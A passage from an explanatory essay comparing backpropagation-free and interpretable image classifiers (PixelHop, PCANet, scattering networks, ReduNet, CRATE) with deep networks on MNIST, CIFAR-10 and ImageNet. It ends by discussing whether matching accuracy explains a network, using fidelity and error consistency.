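The third step works because a filter of length 1 can't give an output larger in magnitude than the length of its input. The ReLU therefore changes nothing and could be left out. Adding a constant doesn't make the layer non-linear either, so the only non-linear operation in this part of the network is pooling, which keeps the largest output in each 2 by 2 block.

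### A network built without backpropagation

Kuo and colleagues used the transform to set the weights of LeNet-5, which has two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They call their method a feedforward design because it sets the weights one layer at a time, from front to back, and doesn't revise them.

The Saab transform supplies the convolutional filters. The fully connected layers come from linear least-squares regression, a standard procedure that finds the weights with the smallest total squared error in a single calculation. Regression needs a target for every layer, but the labels provide targets only for the last one, so the program creates the others by clustering. It uses k-means to sort the training images of each digit into 12 groups (those for 7, for example, might correspond to different ways of writing it) and trains the first fully connected layer to recognise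 the resulting 120 groups. The second layer is trained the same way with 84 outputs, and the third predicts the ten digits.

They compared this network with one trained by backpropagation and with a hybrid that keeps the Saab filters but trains the three fully connected layers by backpropagation. The CIFAR-10 networks have the same number of layers but more filters.

| Design | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
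|---|---|---|
| Saab filters and regression | 97.2% | 62% |
| Saab filters and trained decision layers | 98.4% | 64% |
| All layers trained | 99.9% | 68% |

On CIFAR-10, the hybrid, which keeps the PCA-based features but trains the decision layers, recovers two of the six points of accuracy lost. The other four are due to the features. On MNIST, according to the published figures, the decision layers account for 1.2 points of the loss and the features for 1.5.

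The 99.9% accuracy for the trained network on MNIST is very unlikely to be right. It would mean about ten errors in 10,000 images, half the estimated human error rate. LeNet-5 reached 99.05% in 1998, and 99.04% when Chen and Kuo (2019) retrained it in *PixelHop*. This figure may be a misprint or the accuracy on training images.

If we use 99.04% instead, the features account for only about 0.6 points of the loss on MNIST, and the decision layers account for 1.2 points, or two-thirds. On CIFAR-10 the features account for the larger share, and using the later figure for the trained network, 68.72%, hardly changes the proportions. PCA filters therefore lose much more accuracy on photographs than on digits.

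As with class subspaces, the reason is probably that PCA ignores the labels. Kuo and colleagues measured how well each output of the second convolutional layer separated the MNIST digits by itself, and the trained network's outputs did better than the feedforward design's. Backpropagation can strengthen a filter that picks out a cat's face even if cats' faces explain little of the variance in the images. The feedforward design was also about as easy to fool with deliberately altered images as the trained network.

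### PixelHop

Chen and Kuo dropped the layout of LeNet-5 but kept the Saab transform in their model, PixelHop, which has four units in a row. Each unit joins the numbers at a pixel with those of its eight neighbours, which makes the list nine times as long, and then uses the Saab transform to shorten it. Pooling between units halves the width and height of the map, so later units cover larger parts of the image.

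LeNet-5 classifies an image from the output of its last convolutional layer, but PixelHop uses the outputs of all four of its units. For each unit, PixelHop sorts the training images of every class into five groups and fits a regression that estimates how close an image is to each of the 50 groups. This is the first step that uses the labels, and the filters are already fixed by then. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel then predicts the class from the combined estimates. PixelHop+ has the same filters but summarises their outputs in three ways (average, largest and smallest) instead of one.

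| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward-designed LeNet-5 | 97.52% | 86.90% | 62.13% |
| Trained LeNet-5 | 99.04% | 91.08% | 68.72% |
| PixelHop | 98.90% | 91.30% | 71.37% |
| PixelHop+ | 99.09% | 91.68% | 72.66% |

PixelHop+ was more accurate than LeNet-5 on all three datasets, though on MNIST it classified only five more images correctly. PixelHop also trained faster on an ordinary processor, taking about 30 minutes on CIFAR-10 to LeNet-5's 45. Its accuracy advantage was larger when labelled images were scarce. With 1/128 of the training images, fewer than 500, it beat LeNet-5 by 1.3 percentage points on MNIST and 13.4 on Fashion-MNIST. PCA needs few images because each one supplies hundreds of patches, and the filters for CIFAR-10 stabilised after 1,000 to 2,500 images.

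Chen and Kuo also changed parts of PixelHop one at a time on Fashion-MNIST. Using only the last unit lowered accuracy from 91.30% to 89.88%. Replacing the support vector machine with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lowered it to 89.31%, below LeNet-5. PixelHop's small lead over LeNet-5 therefore depends on the final classifier. All these variants use PCA-based filters, so they do not repeat the random-filter control.

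Results from two other methods give some idea of what the filters add. In *Feature Engineering is Not Dead*, Sen, Maiti and colleagues (2025) cite 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST for a support vector machine applied directly to the pixels, only 1.6 points below PixelHop. Their own classifier, a support vector machine using hand-made measurements of edges, texture and irregularity, reached 91.23%, about the same as PixelHop. On CIFAR-10, however, it reached only 64.81%, so PixelHop's features appear to help more on colour photographs than on pictures of clothes.

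### E-PixelHop

In *E-PixelHop*, Yang, Magoulianitis and Kuo (2021) raised the accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 76.18%. Their program first applies PCA to the colours. The leading component holds 91% of the variance in red, green and blue, and the second another 7%, so the program processes these two separately and drops the third. A classifier then predicts the label at every position in the map, separately for different patch sizes. Many positions show only grass or sky, so the program combines each prediction with those from neighbouring positions and smaller patches. Another classifier merges the results into one prediction for the image.

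The second stage distinguishes between similar classes. If the two most likely labels are cat and dog, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs chooses between them. This can't help when the correct label is not among the top two, which limits the final accuracy to 87.75%.

The program also makes eight versions of each image by cropping, mirroring or changing the contrast, and averages the predictions for the eight versions of a test image. The contribution of each part is visible in the following results:

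| Version | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| First stage, without altered copies | 68.69% |
| First stage, with altered copies | 73.72% |
| Both stages, with altered copies | 76.18% |

The altered copies add five percentage points of accuracy, twice as much as the second stage. Without them, the first stage matches LeNet-5's 68.72%. Yang and colleagues took the LeNet-5 figure from the earlier comparison and do not report training LeNet-5 with altered copies, which commonly help deep networks too. Part of E-PixelHop's lead over LeNet-5 may therefore come from the extra images.

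E-PixelHop's transparency is also doubtful. Yang and colleagues describe every step of the earlier PixelHop methods as explainable, and this is fair for the filters. But XGBoost does all the classification in E-PixelHop, from single positions to the final label. It builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The sum of a long series of trees, which takes the outputs of other such sums as input, is much harder for a person to follow than one small tree.

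### The gap on CIFAR-10

LeNet-5 is a weak baseline for all these methods. It was designed in the 1990s for handwritten digits, and the CIFAR-10 version differs only in taking colour input and having more filters. Chen and Kuo chose it because its complexity is similar to PixelHop's, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare small models. But Network in Network was already about 21 points more accurate by 2014.

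| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Feedforward-designed LeNet-5 | 62.13% |
| Hand-made features and support vector machine | 64.81% |
| Trained LeNet-5 | 68.72% |
| PixelHop+ | 72.66% |
| E-PixelHop | 76.18% |
| PCANet | 77.14% |
| PCANet with two filter sizes | 78.67% |
| k-means filters | 79.60% |
| Network in Network, listed in 2014 | 89.59% |
| Later deep networks | over 95% |

The last figure comes from Sen and colleagues, and the best networks exceed it. In 2020 the Vision Transformer, which Google researchers first trained on about 300 million other photographs, reached 99.5%. The PCA-based methods used only the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so the comparison is not like for like. But even a deep network with 95% accuracy makes fewer than a quarter as many errors as the better version of PCANet.

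E-PixelHop came out seven years after PCANet but is slightly less accurate, even though PCANet used no altered copies of the images. Kuo's group was aiming for more than accuracy. Kuo and Madni named the approach "green learning" and listed its goals as low energy use, small models, little computation and a decision process that people can follow. PCANet's 26,880 numbers per image fit these goals poorly.

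### More layers and supervised filters

PCANet is hard to extend beyond two stages because each extra stage multiplies the number of maps, and each filter added to the last stage doubles the number of possible codes. In *Deep Residual Compensation Convolutional Network without Backpropagation*, Alotaibi and Wilson avoided both problems. Each of their filters combines all the maps, as in an ordinary convolutional network, and a covariance matrix of the filter outputs replaces the code counts. Their network for CIFAR-10 has 937 layers.

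Each layer has its own classifiers, and those after the first learn to correct the errors of earlier layers. For example, an image might belong to class A when the first layer gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The program aims for 0.8 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the errors are +0.4, −0.6 and 0. Because the largest error is the excess for B, the second layer learns to recognise this image as a case of "too much B", and the program subtracts the second layer's output from the first's. If the second layer predicts B with certainty and the correction has full weight, the new scores are 0.4, −0.4 and 0, and the program chooses A.

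Alotaibi and Wilson report that this network is more accurate than all earlier ones in the PCANet family and competitive with several networks trained by gradient descent. However, only half of its filters are principal components, and the other half come from LDA, which uses the labels. The CIFAR-10 version has 50 filters in each layer, nearly 47,000 in total, and up to two classifiers per layer. A person could inspect any one of these parts but could hardly follow the whole calculation.

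Kuo's group has also started using class labels to design filters. According to *On filter design in deep convolutional neural network* (2024), a review, the successive versions of PixelHop changed the arrangement of the Saab transform but kept the same basic filters. The group's laboratory, MCL, now uses LDA to build convolution filters that point in directions that separate the classes. It also adds features from the least-squares normal transform, which divides the classes into two sets in many different ways and uses regression to find a direction that separates each pair of sets. MCL reports that these features improved the results of PixelHop++, a smaller version of PixelHop, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it still wanted higher accuracy.

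LDA filters gave PCANet almost no benefit in 2014, so they may not help here. One difference is that PCANet kept only the sign of every filter output, which may have discarded much of what the labels contributed.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Classification via Subspace Learning Machine with Soft Partitioning (SLM/SP)*, moved further from the original idea. They feed PixelHop-style features into a decision tree with soft branches. An ordinary tree sends each image left or right, but this one assigns a probability to each direction and combines the predictions at the ends of the branches. Small neural networks compute the probabilities and are trained together by gradient descent. In a second version, the branches also contain convolutional layers taken from efficient deep networks. Fu and colleagues found that this version performed far better than the first, which learned only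 the decisions. The improvement came from features learned with labels and gradient descent, a kind of training the feedforward design was meant to avoid.

### Medical images

Green learning has had more success in medicine. *Interpretable and backpropagation-free Green Learning for efficient multi-task echocardiographic segmentation and classification* (Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to heart ultrasound videos from 10,030 patients. The program outlines the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and estimates whether the share of blood it pumps out with each beat is above 50%, 40% to 50%, or below 40%. Doctors use these ranges to choose treatments for heart failure.

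The filters come from the Saab transform, applied to small blocks that extend over both space and time. XGBoost then draws the outline, first coarsely and then in finer steps, and separately predicts the range. It predicted the correct range for 94.3% of the test videos, and its outlines had a Dice score of 0.912, where 1 means perfect overlap with an expert's outline. The program did better than several three-dimensional deep networks that Kao and colleagues trained on the same videos, with less than a tenth as many parameters. Kuo's group has also begun to use green learning to clean up low-dose CT scans (Wang, Wu and Kuo, 2026, *A Green Learning Approach to LDCT Image Restoration*).

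Heart scans suit these methods better than CIFAR-10 does. Every scan shows the same organ, and the program crops closely around it, so the images are roughly aligned. PCANet also did well on roughly aligned images. There are only thousands of labelled videos to learn from, but PCA needs few examples to find its filters.

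## What happens on large photographs?

The papers on class subspaces, PCANet and E-PixelHop report no ImageNet results, so they don't show how close principal components alone would come to a deep network's accuracy on large photographs. The closest evidence comes from models that keep part of their structure simple, such as fixed filters or low-dimensional subspaces, and train the rest by gradient descent.

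ImageNet results are given as top-1 accuracy, which is ordinary accuracy, and top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the five most likely ones. Top-5 accuracy allows for photographs that show several objects. AlexNet, whose success in 2012 turned most computer vision researchers to deep learning, scores 56.5% top-1 and 79.1% top-5 in a standard implementation.

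### Why variance is a poor guide

If an object covers 5% of a photograph and its pixels vary about as much as the others, it accounts for only about 5% of the total variance, and the rest comes from the background. A change in lighting alters nearly every pixel, so it also produces a lot of variance. PCA that keeps 80% of the variance could therefore keep the lighting and scenery but lose the object.

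Variation in position causes a different problem. If a dog is equally likely to appear anywhere in the frame, the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them. Apart from edge effects, the eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are waves of light and dark, which are the same for dogs, buses and mushrooms. Classes still differ in how much they vary along each wave, but in most photographs the broad, smooth waves account for most of the variation, so the leading subspaces of different classes nearly coincide.

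The effect is already visible on small photographs. Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, point out that the average image of each MNIST class looks like a distinct digit, while the average images of the CIFAR-10 classes are almost uniform and differ mainly in colour. A linear classifier applied directly to the pixels misclassified 7.4% of MNIST test images and 60.5% of CIFAR-10 test images.

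Chan and colleagues expected PCANet to fall short on ImageNet. They suggested aligning the objects and scaling them to the same size beforehand, adding more stages, or using labels to choose the filters. The designs below mostly rely on labels.

### BagNet

Before deep networks, many of the best image classifiers counted how often certain small patterns occurred in a picture and ignored where they were. These "bag-of-features" methods reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, kept this approach but used a deep network to find the patterns.

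Their model, BagNet, is a version of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which do not look at neighbouring positions, so that each output depends on a patch of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The network turns each patch p into a list of 2,048 numbers, f(p). The score of class c for the whole image is then

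s_c = (1/N) Σ w_c · f(p)

where w_c is a list of weights for the class and the sum runs over all N patches. Each term is the evidence that one patch contributes, and plotting the terms at the positions of their patches gives an exact map of where the score came from.

BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, slightly above AlexNet, using patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the picture's area. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it reached 87.6%. It processed about 155 images a second, compared with about 570 for ResNet-50.

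The maps showed that BagNet often recognised a tench, a large freshwater fish, by the fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for photographs. In another picture, it mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like apple. The scoring rule also ignores how parts fit together, so a picture of five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one.

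A person can follow BagNet's last step, the addition, but not the calculation of f(p). Gradient descent sets all the weights, including those in the many layers that turn a patch into 2,048 numbers. The map shows that the fingers counted towards "tench", but not how the network recognised them as fingers.

Brendel and Bethge also checked whether ordinary networks use the same parts of a picture as BagNet. When they covered the 100 small squares, about an eighth of the image, that the 17-pixel BagNet's map ranked highest, ResNet-50's average confidence in its leading class fell to 0.26. When they instead chose the squares using maps computed from ResNet-50 itself, the best of four methods lowered its confidence only to 0.38. VGG-16, an older network, resembled BagNet in two other ways. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when an algorithm scrambled the pictures into textures that people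 find hard to recognise, and parts of a picture more than about 30 pixels apart hardly affected each other's influence on its output. Distant parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

### Fixed wavelets and a learned dictionary

The mathematician Stéphane Mallat and his colleagues instead fixed the filters by hand. The filters are wavelets, short ripples that fade out on all sides, each with its own width and angle. A scattering transform applies the wavelets at every position, removes the signs of the outputs and averages the results over a neighbourhood. Averaging loses fine detail, so the transform also applies a second round of wavelets to the outputs of the first before averaging them. Small shifts and distortions of an object then change the final numbers only slightly and almost linearly.

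This suits digits, which mostly differ by such distortions. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) notes that the theory is most natural when the members of a class are slightly bent versions of one template. Photographs of dogs differ in more ways than that. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zarka, Thiry and colleagues found that a linear classifier on the scattering numbers reached only 26.1% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

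They therefore added one learned step. The scattering transform describes an image by 1,539 numbers at each position of a 14 by 14 grid, which a linear operation reduces to 256. Call this shorter list β. The program approximates β by adding up a few entries from a dictionary D of 2,048 patterns. It looks for the non-negative weights α that minimise

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σ α_m

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises using many weights or large ones, and a larger λ makes more of them exactly zero. On ImageNet, only about 4% of the weights, or roughly 80 of the 2,048, were nonzero.

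PCA would describe every β with the same few directions. A sparse code uses a different small set of patterns for each β, so the approximations lie in many subspaces instead of one. The patterns also differ from PCA's directions because gradient descent chooses them to reduce classification errors.

The program finds the weights in 12 steps, and each step has the form of a network layer:

α ← ReLU(α + Dᵀ(β − Dα) − λₙ)

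The term in brackets after Dᵀ is the part of β that the current weights do not reproduce. Each step adds weight to patterns that match this remainder, then subtracts a threshold λₙ and sets negative results to zero. The threshold starts high and falls with each step. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues checked that the result was close to the true minimum, with a relative squared error of 0.02 after 12 steps.

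| Classifier input | Final classifier | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | Linear | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Scattering | Network with two hidden layers | 42.0% | 65.3% |
| Scattering and sparse code | Linear | 51.6% | 73.7% |
| Scattering and sparse code | Network with two hidden layers | 59.2% | 81.0% |

The full version was more accurate than AlexNet, but its final classifier has two hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each, which are no easier to interpret than those of other networks. The version with a linear classifier, whose weights apply directly to dictionary patterns, was less accurate than AlexNet.

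The experiment also included a small test of PCA. Gradient descent normally sets the linear operation that reduces 1,539 numbers to 256. Replacing this operation with PCA or leaving it out lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while removing the sparse code lowered it by almost 16. PCA was good enough for compressing the description, but most of the improvement came from the sparse code's patterns, which were learned with labels.

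Zarka, Thiry and colleagues then replaced Dᵀ in the formula with a separate matrix learned by gradient descent, and top-1 accuracy rose from 59.2% to 62.8%. But the 12 steps no longer minimised anything like the original expression, which invalidated the mathematical account of what the layers compute.

### Learning at every scale

Zarka, Guth and Mallat moved the learning inside the scattering transform. Their network still uses fixed wavelets to compare neighbouring positions. Between scales, a learned matrix combines the numbers at each position into a shorter list. This is an orthogonal projection, as in PCA, but gradient descent chooses the directions using the labels. A further learned step expands the list, shrinks every number towards zero by a fixed threshold and projects the result back, which pulls images of the same class closer together.

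All versions end in a linear classifier. Fixed projections gave 27.0% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, learned projections 57.7%, and the full network 70.3%. The full network has 12 layers and did slightly better than ResNet-18, an ordinary 18-layer network that reached 69.8%. Some of the improvement over the fixed version may come from using six scales instead of four, but the improvement is so large that the extra scales probably don't explain most of it.

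This is the clearest case in which a design with hand-made spatial filters matches a standard deep network on ImageNet. Its filters are easy to read because each wavelet has a known width and angle, but its learned matrices are not, and Zarka, Guth and Mallat call understanding them a major open problem. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) analyses how depth, width, filters and pooling affect how well scattering networks separate classes. It shows that some separate them poorly, although it is easy to construct others that separate them well.

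### Coding rate reduction

Yi Ma, who co-wrote PCANet, later led a group at Berkeley that returned to class subspaces. The group cites estimates that ImageNet pictures vary in only about 40 independent ways, compared with 35 for CIFAR-10 and at most 15 for MNIST digits. But these variations are curved. For example, two numbers can describe an object's position in the frame, yet the images produced by sliding it around do not lie on a plane, so a flat subspace needs many dimensions to hold them. The group proposed flattening each class before using subspaces.

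Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ReduNet* (Kwan Ho Ryan Chan, not the Chan of PCANet), measure success with the coding rate. This is roughly the number of bits per image needed to record a set of feature lists to within an error ε. For m lists of d numbers each, placed side by side as the columns of a matrix Z, the rate is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ)

The link with PCA becomes visible if we write λ₁, …, λ_d for the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ/m, the matrix of uncentred PCA. The formula is then

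R(Z) = ½ Σ log(1 + dλᵢ/ε²)

Each principal component adds to the rate according to its variance, and a component with no variance adds nothing. The rate is therefore low when the points lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

Coding rate reduction compares the rate of the whole set with the average rate of the classes, weighted by their sizes:

ΔR = R(Z) − Σ (mⱼ/m) R(Zⱼ)

For ΔR to be large, the images of each class must lie in a small subspace while all the classes together fill as much space as possible. The features must have a fixed length, because otherwise just enlarging them would raise ΔR.

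For example, if there are two equally large classes with two features per image, all lists have length 1, ε = 0.5 and logarithms are to base 2, then d/ε² is 8.

| Arrangement | Rate of the whole | Average rate of the classes | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each class on its own line, at right angles | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.74 |
| Both classes on the same line | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Both classes spread evenly in all directions | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |

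In the first row, the whole set has variance ½ along both axes, so its rate is ½(log 5 + log 5) = 2.32 bits. Each class has variance 1 along its own line and none across it, so its rate is ½ log 9 = 1.58 bits. Chan, Yu and colleagues prove that, given enough dimensions, the best arrangement puts the classes in subspaces at right angles to each other. If ε is small enough, each class also uses all the dimensions available to it. Ordinary training tends instead to squeeze each class towards a single point.

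### ReduNet

Chan, Yu and colleagues trained an ordinary network, ResNet-18, to increase ΔR on CIFAR-10. They then ran PCA on the features of each class and assigned test images to the nearest subspace. This reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the same network trained with the usual loss. Shen applied nearly the same rule to pixels, but here a deep network does the flattening. The new objective helped much more when half the training labels were wrong, reaching 84.3% accuracy compared with 60.3% for the usual loss.

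ReduNet does without such a network. It treats the features of the training images as points that can move, and moves them a little at a time in the direction that raises ΔR fastest. Each move becomes one layer:

z ← z + η(Ez − Σ γⱼπⱼCⱼz)

followed by scaling z back to length 1. Here η is the step size, γⱼ is the share of training images in class j, and πⱼ is the probability that z belongs to that class.

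The matrix E comes from uncentred PCA on all the features in the current layer. It splits z into its principal components and multiplies each one by a number proportional to 1/(1 + dλᵢ/ε²). In the example above, a direction with variance 1 would get one-ninth of the weight of a direction with zero variance. Adding Ez therefore pushes points towards directions with little or no variance. Cⱼ is built in the same way from the features of class j alone, so Cⱼz is mostly the part of z that lies outside the subspace of that class. Subtracting it moves the image's features towards that subspace.

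The labels give πⱼ for training images, but for a new image ReduNet estimates it from the length of the leftover, Cⱼz. A shorter leftover gives a higher probability, so every layer contains a soft version of the nearest-subspace rule.

The designer chooses the step size, ε, the number of layers and, for images, a set of initial filters, which may be random. The training data then determine every matrix in a single pass from front to back, without backpropagation, although gradient descent can train the network further. Of the designs in this section, ReduNet stays closest to PCA. Each matrix has a known purpose, and a person can examine its eigenvectors, but following an image through dozens of layers is harder.

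The reported tests of ReduNet are small. One used 100 training images of rotated digits and 40 layers. Another used artificial points in three dimensions and 2,000 layers, far more than necessary. Scaling up is hard because each layer needs one matrix for the whole dataset and one for every class, or 1,001 matrices for ImageNet, and computing each one requires inverting a large matrix. *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function* (2025) derives a more accurate formula for the coding rate. A successor to ReduNet, AR-ReduNet, uses this formula and readjusts it at every layer. This improves the objective, but AR-ReduNet still needs a separate matrix for each class.

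### CRATE

In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) made the idea work on ImageNet by giving up the forward calculation of the weights. Their network, CRATE, is a kind of transformer. A transformer for images cuts the picture into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, called a token. In a step called attention, it updates every token with a weighted average of information from the others.

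CRATE's objective is to make

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

as large as possible, where Z now holds the tokens of one image and ‖Z‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. The middle term adds up the coding rates of the tokens after projection onto several subspaces U₁, …, U_K. These no longer belong to classes such as "dog" or "bus". All images share them, and every layer has its own set.

A layer first compresses the tokens. For each subspace, it projects all the tokens, measures how similar the projections are and replaces each projection with an average weighted towards similar ones. It then combines the results from all the subspaces and adds them to the tokens. Yu and colleagues derive this operation as an approximate step towards a lower Rᶜ. It is nearly the same as ordinary attention, but CRATE uses one matrix, the basis of the subspace, where an ordinary transformer learns three.

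The layer then uses a dictionary to make the tokens sparser, with almost the same formula as the scattering network of Zarka, Thiry and colleagues. It does this instead of increasing R(Z), which would again require inverting a large matrix. The derivation assumes that the dictionary patterns are nearly at right angles to each other, so that the sparse code has about the same coding rate as the tokens it replaces.

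CRATE learns its subspaces and dictionaries by backpropagation on the usual classification loss, so the subspaces are not the principal components of any set of data. The table compares CRATE with the Vision Transformer (ViT), using results from Yu and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 million | 69.2% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% |
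| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% |

Yu and colleagues describe these results as very close to ViT's. That description is fair for CRATE-Base and ViT-Small, which are about the same size and 1.6 points apart. But the gap is almost five points for the smallest models, and CRATE-Large comes within 0.2 points of ViT-Tiny only with more than 13 times as many parameters.

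They also call CRATE "fully mathematically interpretable", meaning that each operation has a derivation and a stated purpose. They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In the trained network, the tokens became more compressed and sparser from layer to layer in most cases. In an untrained network with the same structure, they did not do so effectively, so the learned weights matter as much as the derivation. Those weights are millions of unlabeled numbers. The theory explains why a layer projects tokens onto a subspace, but not whether that subspace relates to fur, wheels or sky.

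### The gap on ImageNet

The ordinary networks in these comparisons were modest even at the time. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-18 from 2015, has a top-5 accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 87.6% for the best BagNet and 89.3% for the best scattering network. In 2022 Google's CoCa, which was first trained on billions of other pictures with labels or captions, reached a top-1 accuracy of 91.0%.

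CRATE has narrowed the gap since 2023. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024) introduced CRATE-α, which has much larger dictionaries, with separate ones for encoding and decoding the tokens. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories, its large version reached 85.1% top-1. The large Vision Transformer of 2020 had reached 85.3% after pretraining on the same collection, though the two differ in patch size and training methods. Part of the improvement came from loosening a constraint imposed by the original derivation, as with the scattering network.

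## Does matching a network's accuracy explain the network?

Shen compares the full class-subspace classifier's 96.12% accuracy on MNIST with the deep network's 98.15%, and infers that understandable methods can account for about 96 of the network's 98 percentage points. The two figures are weak evidence about how the network recognises the digits, though they are good evidence about how hard the digits are. Checking whether the two models make the same mistakes and respond to the same features of an image would give better evidence about the network.

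### What is sound in the argument

The strongest version of the argument is that a classifier built from average shapes, slants and shifts gets nearly as many digits right as a deep network, so only the last two percentage points of accuracy call for a more elaborate mechanism. On this view, the rest of the network's accuracy is not a sign that it does something ordinary methods can't, though people often treat it as one.

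Shen works in finance, where the US Federal Reserve expects banks to validate their models. One way is to compare a complex model with a simpler benchmark. If the benchmark does nearly as well, the bank can ask whether the complex model is worth the extra risk.

The conclusion about the task is correct, because one simple method that reaches 96% proves that simple methods can solve most of MNIST. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) trace the success of deep networks largely to regularities in the images. For example, brightness changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edge, and few pictures fall halfway between a cat and a dog. But they treat why a network succeeds as a separate question from how a person could interpret its decisions. The patterns a network relies on may not match anything people have a name for.

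The conclusion about the network does not follow, because the program computes the class subspaces without using any information about the network. If the network had reached 98.15% in a very different way, the program would still have produced the same components and the same 96.12%, and the same argument would have applied equally well to that network.

In Shen's example, a deep network prices a rarely traded municipal bond at $94.15, and a trader has to decide whether to sell $600 million of it at that price. The trader wants to know how the network arrived at $94.15. A second model that predicts prices about as well on average might give a different price for this bond, or the same price for different reasons.

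### Counting right answers and errors

The simpler model makes about twice as many errors as the network, 388 compared with 185. This difference looks small when expressed as a ratio of accuracies, because the simpler model's 96.12% is 97.9% of the network's 98.15%.

The same division gives odd results for other classifiers. For example, a program that ignores the image and always answers "1" is right on 1,135 of the 10,000 test images.

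| Classifier | Test accuracy | Share of the network's 98.15% |
|---|---|---|
| Always "1" | 11.35% | 11.6% |
| Linear classifier | 88.0% | 89.7% |
| Class subspaces with rotations and error groups | 96.12% | 97.9% |
| Nearest neighbours on 30 principal components | 97.38% | 99.2% |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 98.6% | 100.5% |
| LeNet-5 | 99.05% | 100.9% |

Always answering "1" involves no recognition, so it can't explain 11.6% of what the network does. Subtracting its 11.35% from both accuracies brings its share to zero but leaves the share for class subspaces at 97.7%. LeNet-5, at the bottom of the table, is itself a deep network, yet it would still explain more than all of the smaller network's accuracy. Nearest neighbours and support vector machines work quite differently from each other, so they can't both be the explanation.

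High accuracy also guarantees that two models agree on most images. Even if the class-subspace classifier and the network never failed on the same image, they would fail on only 388 + 185 = 573 images in total. They must therefore both be right on at least 9,427 images, or 94.27% of the test set, whatever each computes. The number of shared errors could be anything from 0 to 185, and would be about 7 if the errors were independent. Shen reports the two totals but does not compare the models image by image.

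### Fidelity

Fidelity measures how often a simpler model gives the same label as the network, whether or not that label is correct. If the network labels a badly written 7 as a 4, a faithful model does too.

Fidelity can't vary much between two models this accurate. Here it must be between 94.27%, if they never misclassify the same image, and 97.97%, because one model makes 203 more errors than the other. Fidelity on the 185 images that the network gets wrong is more useful, since it could be anything from 0% to 100%. A high value would suggest that the two models rely on similar features, though almost any classifier would misread some badly written digits in the same way.

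One way to raise fidelity is to train the simple model on the network's answers instead of the true labels. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues did this in some experiments in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019). A simple model trained this way depends on the network it is supposed to explain, unlike class subspaces computed from the true labels.

### Error consistency

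Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. It looks only at whether each answer is right or wrong. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two classifiers. If their errors are independent, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be about

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency compares this with the observed share, c_obs:

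κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 1 means the two classifiers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means they share as many errors as chance would produce, and a negative value means they share fewer.

For the class-subspace classifier and the network, c_exp is 94.41%. The next table shows how κ depends on the unknown number of shared errors.

| Shared errors | Both right | Both right or both wrong | κ |
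|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,427 | 94.27% | −0.03 |
| 7 | 9,434 | 94.41% | 0.00 |
| 100 | 9,527 | 96.27% | 0.33 |
| 185 | 9,612 | 97.97% | 0.64 |

The published accuracies are compatible with every row, from slightly less overlap than chance to complete overlap on the network's errors.

In the last row, the class-subspace classifier repeats all of the network's mistakes but also makes 203 others, so κ is only 0.64. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, therefore warn against interpreting κ without the two accuracies. When the accuracies are equal, κ is the proportion of results that one classifier would have to copy from the other if it produced the rest independently.

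Klein and colleagues also show that κ is noisy, especially when a classifier is so accurate that there are few errors to compare. With 400 images, a typical 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so with 100 shared errors the interval would be about 0.1 wide, which is narrow enough to tell substantial overlap from chance.

Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. People and networks were both roughly 96% accurate on ordinary photographs. To produce more errors, the researchers also used line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

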